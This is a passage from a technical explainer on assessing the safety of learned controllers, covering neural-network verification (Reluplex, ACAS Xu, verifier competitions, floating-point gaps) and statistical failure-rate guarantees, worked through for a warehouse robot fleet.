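The warehouse could use the same approach with two parts, 0.86 metres on floors the robot has good reason to consider dry and 1.43 metres everywhere else. The assessor can then ask how often a robot mistakes a wet floor for a dry one. If this happens in 1 of every 100 wet encounters, and the robot still brakes at the last moment in 1 of every 20 cases, the fleet's collisions fall from 2 a year to 0.02. That is a tenth of the breaches its target allows, but the 1 in 100 rate must be measured in tests on wet floors,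 because it can't be derived from a proof about braking.

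## Verifying a neural network against a formal specification

A shield limits a robot's actions regardless of what its network has learned, but some guarantees depend on the network itself. For example, a learned Lyapunov function may rise between the states its designers sampled, and a robot without a shield relies entirely on its policy. For such cases, researchers have written verifiers, programs that check whether a trained network meets a specification for every input in a region, including untested ones.

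If $N$ is the network, $X$ the region of inputs and $Y$ the set of permitted outputs, the question is whether

$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it reports a proof, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

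Most of the difficulty comes from the activation functions between a network's layers. The most common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If each ReLU is fixed in one of these two cases, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

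### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the output

$$\text{ReLU}(x-y) + \text{ReLU}(y-x)$$

Suppose the specification requires the output to stay below 1.5. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of each quantity in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives at most 1 and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows both ReLUs to reach 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be both larger and smaller than $y$.

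Splitting into cases solves this. If $x \ge y$, the second ReLU is zero and the output is $x-y$, which is at most 1. If $y \ge x$, the output is $y-x$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the specification had required an output below 0.9, the verifier could have returned the counterexample $x=1$, $y=0$.

Verifiers that calculate bounds and split whenever the bounds are too loose use branch and bound. They can split on a ReLU, as here, or cut the input region into smaller boxes. They also use better bounds than plain intervals. For $z$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never lies above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

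$$\frac{x-y+1}{2} + \frac{y-x+1}{2} = 1$$

which proves the property without any split, because the lines keep track of how the two terms depend on $x$ and $y$. In a deep network the gaps between lines and ReLUs add up from layer to layer, so the verifier usually has to split as well.

Constraint solving instead assumes that a counterexample exists. When $x \ge y$, it would have to satisfy $x-y \ge 1.5$, $x \le 1$ and $y \ge 0$, which is impossible. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent temporarily, repairs the inconsistency during the search, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. The paper also proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known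 method is fast on every network.

### ACAS Xu: what the proofs of 2017 covered

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was Reluplex's test case and became the field's standard example. It gives the aircraft that carries it, the ownship, one of five advisories about another aircraft, the intruder. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could steer the ownship towards the intruder.

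The designers had calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. That network gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

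Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
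| For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Consistent advisories in a given region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved for all |

The 41 proofs in the first row took four and a half days of computing. The single counterexample near the bottom was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and retraining was meant to remove it.

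The 35 counterexamples in the second row arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which can continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the requirement was stricter than necessary.

### Why a proved advisory is not a collision rate

None of the ten properties mentions a collision. One property is that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and a network that always turned into the intruder's path would satisfy it. The property also covers only one advisory at a time, while an encounter can last over two minutes with a new advisory every second, and later advisories can undo the effect of earlier ones. To estimate a collision rate from this property, an assessor would need to know how often aircraft meet and in what positions, how they respond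 to a sequence of advisories, how accurate the sensors are, and what the intruder does.

Three years after Reluplex, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) still noted the lack of a proof that no collision can happen. Such a proof has to be closed-loop, meaning it follows the aircraft and the networks together over time. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gave such a proof for two simplified open-source systems, one for vertical advisories and one for horizontal ones.

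In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to verify the original 45 networks over their full operating range. They made the task as easy for the system as they could by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally with no vertical separation.

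Their method works backwards from collisions. It divides all possible collision states into about 1.27 million groups and calculates where the aircraft in each group could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks to see which of those earlier states would have produced the required advisory, and repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are out of the system's range, more than 18 kilometres apart. To keep the number of states finite, the analysis rounds positions, speeds and headings before they enter the network. Whenever it found a collision in this rounded system, Bak and Tran replayed the encounter with the original networks.

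The researchers usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, the intruder was catching up from behind and the ownship was already moving out of its path, but the networks turned the ownship back into it. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped round from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

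The method also proved safety in part of the range. For an ownship flying at 305 to 366 metres per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collision. This proof covers the rounded system, not the original networks. Bak and Tran suggest that a manufacturer could keep the rounding in the product, which would then behave like a large lookup table that a computer can check entry by entry.

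The result doesn't give a collision rate either. When Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same height, about 1 in 88,000 ended in a near collision, but they drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range, unlike in real traffic. In an earlier study with more realistic encounters and sensor noise, the estimated probability was about 1 in 10,000. In such studies, researchers usually judge a system by whether it reduces the total number of near collisions. A system can do very well by that measure and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened, as in the tail chase.

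Some verifiers do calculate a probability. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) bounds how often the ACAS Xu networks violate the second property in the table, assuming every input in the region is equally likely. The result is a share of the input region, not of flights, and the designers had accepted violations of this property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports tighter bounds for the same property but describes it differently, calling an output unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Under the original scoring, the lowest score marks the best advisory, and "clear of conflict" is the right advisory for a distant, slow intruder. The description may be a slip, but an assessor would need the specification file to know what the tool measured.

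Properties of single advisories are much more useful when engineers derive them from the motion of the aircraft. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a set of vertical advisories that earlier work had proved safe for unlimited time, and checks whether the network's advisories stay within that set. The warehouse could do the same with the stopping-distance formula. If the network commands a stop whenever the measured distance falls below 0.86 metres at 1.5 metres per second, engineers can use the braking proof to derive a statement about collisions that applies when the floor is dry and the person stands still.

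### How large a network can be

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers eleven teams, whose tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. Eight teams had entered the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and solved 94% of the problems.

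| Networks | Size of each | Problems solved by the overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be easy to verify | Not stated | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

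Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. These problems included the property on which Reluplex had timed out.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems changed only a single pixel. The winner failed to solve 77 of the transformer problems, although the transformers were about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. Transformers use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had removed the easy ones beforehand. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, are working on better bounds for such networks, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) is about spreading the computation over many processors.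 Even VGG16 is far smaller than the general-purpose models that some researchers hope to verify.

For controllers, two smaller sets of problems matter more. The first tests whether a learned Lyapunov function decreases everywhere in a region for a simulated quadrotor, including between the sampled states. Two tools settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The second tests whether learned barrier-style certificates keep a machine within its limits from every state they permit. Of 12 certificates, 6 passed and 6 failed. An assessor can therefore reasonably ask a supplier to verify a small learned certificate. But the simulated quadrotor in the first set is a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor, so a proof still depends on how accurate the imitation is.

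Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner. All of them may be correct, but the α,β-CROWN team, which assembled the set, had filtered out most problems with known counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" might have scored just as well. The organisers rejected 10 of ACT's answers to other problems, 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second and had no rejected answers.

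In most cases the organisers don't know the right answer, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They hope to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an assessor should ask for the result of a second, independently written verifier.

### Real numbers and floating-point hardware

Most verifiers model a network's calculations using exact real numbers, but computers round after every step. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A network performs millions of such operations, and different chips and software libraries perform them in different orders.

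Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They took images for which a complete verifier had proved that no small change would alter the network's label. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove this. They then had the verifier find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the result. They tested 64 images with each of five common ways of running the network, making 320 cases. In 82 of these, they found a permitted change that altered the label, which the verifier had proved impossible. The fastest but least precise method of calculation accounted for 32 of the 82.

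Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary doesn't guarantee protection against rounding errors, because a network can magnify them. They suggest calculating bounds that include the rounding of one particular implementation, or designing networks with values so coarse that rounding can't matter. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even verifiers that allow for rounding may miss outputs that occur on the deployed hardware, and that every verifier its authors know of has this problem. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues study tools that check the network's code, including its arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses floating-point arithmetic in verification.

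This is probably the least worrying gap for the fleet. Jia and Rinard had to search for inputs at the edge of what the verifier could prove, and nobody in the warehouse is doing that. The gap matters more for a supplier whose product faces attackers. In either case, the assessor should ask which chip and library the proof assumes, and whether the robots use them.

### A stable label can be wrong

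Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image $x_0$ if it gives the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from $x_0$ by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(x_0)$$

A certificate of this kind doesn't require the label to be right. If a network classifies a crouching picker as a cardboard box, a verifier may well prove that the network will still do so under every small change to the input.

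Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One of the competition's networks sorts small photographs into ten classes. It labels 83.5% of them correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 levels labels only 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% certified. In this example, training for resistance to larger changes led to many more ordinary mistakes, which could easily outweigh the benefit for a robot that has to recognise people.

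The permitted changes are also very small compared with those in a warehouse. One set of 100 problems covers indoor robots whose cameras move slightly, and the winner proved 93 of them. But a typical camera movement in these problems is a hundredth of a millimetre, while a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres between two decisions. Changing a picker's trousers from white to black alters thousands of pixels by far more than 8 levels.

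Some researchers describe more realistic changes with a second network that generates images. In one set of these problems, the generator slants handwritten digits, and several tools solved all 72. The proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, so for the warehouse, someone would have to show that it can produce images of every picker who might step into the aisle.

### The scanner that reports nothing

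Suppose the supplier proves the following property of the robot's policy, for every possible scanner reading and every speed:

$$\text{scanner reports an object within stopping distance} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{policy commands a stop}$$

Even if the verifier is correct and the proof accounts for rounding, the robot can still fail to stop for a person. If a picker in black trousers steps into the aisle, the cloth may reflect too little laser light for the scanner to detect, and the robot will drive on. This doesn't violate the property, which requires a stop only when the scanner detects an object.

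If the scanner misses 1 person in 2,000, the fleet has 20 encounters a year with a person it has not detected. The separate cut-off also uses a laser, and fails in perhaps 1 in 10 of these encounters. The fleet would then breach the separation distance about twice a year, ten times what the target allows, even though the proof of the policy is correct.

The supplier can't fix this by writing "person" instead of "object", because the verifier can reason only about the network's inputs, which are the same for this picker as for an empty aisle. The supplier needs another remedy, such as a radar, reflective strips on the trousers, or a different requirement. For example, the picker's legs block the echo from the rack behind them, so if the robot has a map of the racks, engineers could require it to stop whenever an expected echo is missing. A verifier could check that requirement. The robot would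 probably stop unnecessarily more often, but it would no longer treat a missing echo as proof of an empty aisle.

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean checking whether meeting that specification achieves what people need where they use the system. A verifier does only verification. To validate the robot, someone has to walk in front of it in black trousers, on wet and dry floors, crouching and carrying boxes, and measure how often it stops. The 35 counterexamples for ACAS Xu also show the need for validation, because the verifier was right about the networks but the requirement didn't describe what the designers wanted.

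### What exhaustive checking adds

Validation tests can't replace verification, because they cover only the cases that someone tries, while a proof covers every input in a specified region. Testing an ACAS Xu network on every combination of 100 values for each of its five inputs would take 10 billion runs and still leave the inputs between those values untested.

Verifiers can also find failures that random testing is very unlikely to reach. When the two aircraft started at different heights, Bak and Tran's 150 million simulations produced about seven near collisions, none with the ownship faster than 105 metres per second. Their backward search found one with the ownship at 294 metres per second. Each counterexample is a concrete input that engineers can replay, so they can learn from it without having to trust the verifier.

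The full set of ACAS Xu checks now runs within six hours, fast enough that developers of a similar network could repeat it after each retraining. This would catch an update that broke a property the previous version satisfied, provided someone had included that property in the specification.

How much a proof reduces the risk depends on what else protects people. Suppose that, besides the scanner's misses, the warehouse policy ignores a correct report in another 1 encounter out of 2,000. Without the cut-off, each cause would lead to 20 breaches a year, so a policy proven never to ignore a correct report would halve the total. The cut-off fails in only 1 in 1,000 of the cases where the scanner has worked, so with it, ignored reports cause 0.02 breaches a year, compared with 2 caused by the scanner missing black trousers. The supplier would do better to spend the money on a second kind of sensor.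 The proof would reduce the risk much more for a machine with no independent cut-off.

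## Converting a statistical guarantee into a failure rate

A proof about a verified network covers every input in a region. Many other guarantees come with a probability, and a supplier may shorten such a guarantee to something like "safe with probability 0.95". To compare this with the fleet's target of 1 breach in 200,000 encounters, the assessor has to convert it into breaches per encounter or per hour. Depending on what the probability refers to, the conversion may take only a multiplication or may be impossible. Researchers use the same letter, $\delta$, for several different probabilities.

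### What δ can mean

| $\delta$ is the chance that | What varies by chance | How often | What $\delta = 0.05$ means for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run breaches a limit | Starting positions, disturbances, what people do | Every mission | Up to 1 mission in 20 has a breach |
| A learned model's error bounds are wrong | The measurements behind the model | Once per model | The proof may fail for all 50 robots at once |
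| A test misled the assessor | Which encounters happened to occur | Once per test | A fleet that misses its target passes at most 1 time in 20 |

The chance that a run breaches a limit is a frequency, so it is easy to convert into a failure rate. Mestres and colleagues used $\delta$ in this sense for their humanoid. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the fleet runs 40,000 missions a year with a person in the path, it may have up to $0.05 \times 40{,}000 = 2{,}000$ breaches a year on those missions.

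In the guarantee that Berkenkamp and colleagues proved for their pendulum, $\delta$ applies to the error bounds of a Gaussian process. Suppose the supplier fits such a model to 500 braking tests and proves that, with probability 0.95, the robot always stops in time. The 0.95 is the probability that the model's error bounds contain the robot's true behaviour everywhere, in which case the robot always stops in time. If the bounds are wrong anywhere, the theorem places no limit on how often the robot fails. The guarantee therefore does not mean 5 failures in 100 stops, or 0.05 failures an hour, which would be 10,000 a year for the fleet.

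Suppose a wrong model would lead to a breach in 1 encounter out of 1,000, or 40 a year. Averaging over both possibilities gives $0.05 \times 40 = 2$ breaches a year, but a fleet would typically have either none or about 40 each year until someone replaced the model. Buying more robots wouldn't spread the risk, because they would all use the same model.

The 0.05 also depends on assumptions. Bounds of this kind usually require a known limit on how irregular the machine's true behaviour can be. $\delta$ then covers only the chance of unlucky measurement noise, not the chance that the limit is wrong, for example because a patch of oil changes the braking abruptly.

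The third meaning of $\delta$ appears in Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They want statistical guarantees of the form

$$P(\text{err} \le \epsilon) > 1-\delta$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the error rate and $\delta$ is the chance that the evidence for this limit was misleading. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the assessor can be 95% confident that the fleet has no more than 40 errors a year in its 40,000 encounters.

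A supplier could reduce $\delta$ to one in a million, advertise "99.9999% confidence", and still allow 40 errors a year. Reducing $\delta$ is also easier than reducing $\epsilon$. If the tests produce no errors, 99.9999% confidence takes only 4.6 times as many tests as 95% confidence, while reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to the fleet's target takes 200 times as many.

### When an error rate is a probability of failure

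IEC 61508 rates a protective function that rarely has to act by its probability of failure on demand. Bensalem and colleagues point out that machine learning already has an equivalent quantity, the generalisation error, if one weights it by the operational profile. The profile $O(x)$ is the probability of meeting each input $x$ in use. If $N(x)$ is the network's answer and $f(x)$ the right one, then

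$$\text{probability of failure on demand} = \sum_{x:\ N(x)\neq f(x)} O(x)$$

This adds up the probabilities of all the inputs the network gets wrong. The two quantities are equal if every input is a demand and every error counts as a failure.

The weighting matters a lot. Suppose the robot's detector misses 1 person in 25 among those who carry a tall box in front of them, and 1 in 5,000 among everyone else. Developers like to include many hard cases, so half of their test images show people with boxes, and the test error is 2%. If only 1% of the people whom the robots meet carry such boxes, the probability of failure is

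$$0.99 \times 0.0002 + 0.01 \times 0.04 \approx 0.0006$$

The test error overstates this by a factor of more than 30. An easier test set could just as well understate it.

In December, perhaps 20% of the people carry tall boxes. The probability of failure rises to about 0.008, almost 14 times the earlier figure, even though the network is unchanged. Researchers call such a change in inputs distribution shift. It can also happen gradually, as pickers get used to the robots and cross closer in front of them. The identity still holds after a shift, but the earlier failure probability no longer applies.

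Errors also differ in their consequences. If the detector reports a person in an empty aisle, the robot stops for no reason, but if it misses a person, that person can get hurt. Suppose one version makes 990 false alarms and 10 misses, and the next makes 400 false alarms and 100 misses. The error rate has halved, but the robot misses ten times as many people. The assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate on its own.

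Then there is the question of what to count as one demand. Suppose the scanner misses a person in 1 reading out of 1,000, and the robot has five readings in which it could still stop. If the misses are independent, all five fail together once in $10^{15}$ encounters, which is practically never. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model with a separate probability that a failure follows another failure. If that probability is 0.9, because black trousers stay black, all five readings fail in

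$$0.001 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.00066$$

of encounters, or 26 a year. The error rate per reading is the same in both cases.

Components can also fail at the same time. Bensalem and colleagues consider an overall error rate for perception sufficient only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, they recommend a guarantee for the particular input. For the fleet, this would mean asking how reliable both the scanner and the cut-off are when the person wears black trousers.

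### The zero-failure bound

The most direct evidence is a count of encounters without a breach. If the true breach probability is $p$ and encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ clean encounters in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

So $n$ clean encounters support a claim that $p$ is at most about $3/n$. The fleet's target is $p = 0.000005$, which requires

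$$\frac{3}{0.000005} = 600{,}000 \text{ encounters}$$

Each robot meets a person once every five hours, so this takes 3 million robot-hours. The whole fleet would need 15 years.

Those 15 years must also be free of breaches. A fleet whose breach rate exactly equals the target would average three breaches over that period and have only a 5% chance of passing. Even a fleet with a tenth of the target rate would fail about one time in four. After one breach, the total needed rises to about 950,000 encounters, or nearly 24 years.

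A supplier who counts decisions instead of encounters can get an impressive number much sooner. One robot makes 600,000 decisions in less than 17 hours, but meets only three or four people in that time.

Staged encounters are a more defensible shortcut. If a test team rolls a dressed dummy into each robot's path once a minute, 50 robots can complete 600,000 encounters in 200 hours. The result applies to the warehouse only if the dummies' movements, clothing and boxes match those of the pickers, in the same proportions. The tests also miss failures that build up over hours of normal work, such as software gradually running out of memory. Even so, an assessor should probably ask for them first, because they avoid a 15-year wait and people can investigate how well the staged encounters match real ones.

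### Aircraft software in 1993 and driverless cars in 2016

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same kind of calculation at NASA for much stricter requirements. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission, which means one failure in about 10 billion hours. At ten inputs a second, like the warehouse robot's controller, the software may fail on only about 3 inputs in $10^{15}$. The expected time until the first failure in a test depends on the number of copies running:

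| Copies on test | Expected test duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The fleet's target allows one breach in a million robot-hours, so it is 10,000 times less strict. Butler and Finelli would have put it in their "moderate" range, where testing is slow but possible.

They also examined the usual shortcuts, including fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Developers of driverless cars see a similar trend in how often human drivers have to take over. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues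 (2020) consider extrapolating this trend useful for planning but not for safety claims.

Another shortcut was to run several independently written programs and let them vote. Suppose three programs each run once a second and fail once in a million executions. If their failures were independent, the combined system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than it predicts.

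The same problem affects the fleet if the supplier tests the policy and the cut-off separately. About 3,000 encounters without a failure would show that the policy fails in at most 1 in 1,000, and 750 trials without one would show that the cut-off fails in at most 4 in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives $4\times10^{-6}$, the limit for encounters in which no stop command reaches the brakes, and the tests would take about a month. But the supplier needs 750 real policy failures to show that the cut-off is this reliable when the policy has failed. At 40 a year, collecting them would take almost 19 years. The supplier could shorten this by recreating the conditions of each known failure and testing the cut-off in them.

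Butler and Finelli made one exception to their pessimism, for systems that rarely receive inputs. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the test time falls to 32 years at one input an hour, and to 16 days at one a month. They dismissed this exception for flight control, where inputs arrive constantly. The warehouse robot also reads its scanner constantly, but it rarely meets people, so staging encounters saves a lot of time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

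The best-known estimate for road vehicles is RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing that they are better would probably take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles.

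Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to RAND's smaller figure of 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle the question, because those 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. RAND's benchmark also includes motorways and every kind of vehicle, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths and doesn't report them as a separate category.

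More frequent events are much easier to measure, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Researchers can detect a difference this large long before they can measure a death rate.

Some engineers suspect that RAND chose its numbers to make testing look hopeless. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a reply by Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher. He defends RAND's conclusion but says it assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, and that accident-free driving is the only evidence. Most attempts to reduce the testing burden add other kinds of evidence.

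### Rare-event simulation

A simulator can run encounters much faster than a warehouse, and rare-event methods make it concentrate on dangerous ones. With importance sampling, engineers might make wet floors 100 times as common as in reality and then count each wet-floor breach as a hundredth of one. With splitting, they save the simulations that come close to a breach and restart many copies from there. If 1 encounter in 20 brings the robot within 1.5 metres of a person, 1 in 20 of those within a metre, 1 in 20 of those within 70 centimetres, and 1 in 20 of those to a breach, the breach probability is

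$$\left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^4 = 6.25\times10^{-6}$$

A few thousand simulations per stage can then replace millions of ordinary ones.

The fleet's engineers hardly need this saving. Their 600,000 encounter missions take 30,000 hours of simulated time, and a computer that runs 2,048 robots at once, as Mestres and colleagues did, would finish in about 15 hours even if each simulation ran in real time. The difficulty is making the simulated warehouse accurate. If the simulated scanner detects black trousers that the real one misses, the estimate leaves out every breach they cause, whatever sampling method the engineers use. Bensalem and colleagues similarly note that images can look photorealistic without matching what a real sensor records.

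An assessor can partly check the simulator's estimate of breaches by comparing its predictions with fleet records for events common enough to observe. If the simulator predicts that robots will pass within a metre of someone 200 times a month and the fleet's robots do so 600 times, the assessor should not rely on its estimate of breaches. Agreement on near passes is encouraging, but breaches may have different causes.

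### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with an assessor's prior beliefs to give the probability that a system meets its target. The 95% in the zero-failure bound instead means that a system worse than the target would get through the same testing without a failure less than 5% of the time.

Normally, the assessor has to state a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and when the tests contain no failures, details that nobody can justify may determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues ask only for a partial belief, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is below some engineering goal $\epsilon$. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then finds the distribution that fits this belief and gives the least favourable result. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is at least

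$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

where $\theta$ is the prior confidence in the goal, and $\epsilon$ is below $p$.

With a goal 100 times better than human drivers, answering RAND's question takes 69 million miles if $\theta$ is 0.9 and 476 million if it is 0.1, compared with RAND's 275 million. The method also requires many more miles than the classical one when a system has had failures. After 43 deaths, supporting a death rate 20% below that of humans would take 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

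The goal can't be 100 times better than the target, because even the improved brakes fail once in a million encounters. A goal of 1 breach in 500,000 encounters is more realistic. With 90% prior confidence in that goal, the fleet needs about 249,000 clean encounters, which would take just over 6 years. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 43 years. With 95%, it needs no tests, because the assessor already has the confidence the tests were meant to provide.

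Most of the work is therefore in justifying $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, developed and verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Such a record may exist for simple laser cut-offs but almost certainly doesn't for a new kind of learned policy, and the supplier's confidence is a poor substitute for it.

The distribution that is least favourable for one question may be too favourable for another. An assessor who wants the expected number of breaches a year therefore has to work out the least favourable distribution for that quantity.

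Evidence can also accumulate during a gradual rollout. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which the size of each stage depends on how much failure-free operation the evidence so far supports. The warehouse might start with five robots in one aisle. This exposes fewer people while the uncertainty is greatest, but early evidence accumulates a tenth as fast.

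### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds error margins to the output of any model, including a neural network. Suppose the robot predicts where a person will be in one second. The supplier records $n$ encounters that played no part in training, measures how far each prediction was off, and sorts these distances. To cover a new person with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the robot draws a circle around its prediction, with the $k$-th smallest distance as the radius, where

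$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 999 encounters and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 950th distance, say 40 centimetres. The next person will be within 40 centimetres of the predicted position with at least 95% probability.

The proof holds even for an inaccurate network, which just gets larger circles. But it assumes that the new encounter comes from the same source as the recorded ones, with nothing to distinguish it from them in advance. December's tall boxes would violate this assumption.

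The 95% is also an average over cases. Suppose 99% of people walk steadily and the circle contains them 96% of the time, while the other 1% turn suddenly and are always outside it. Overall coverage is $0.99 \times 0.96 \approx 95\%$, so the guarantee holds even though it protects nobody who turns. Developers can calibrate separately for groups they know about, but each group needs enough data of its own.

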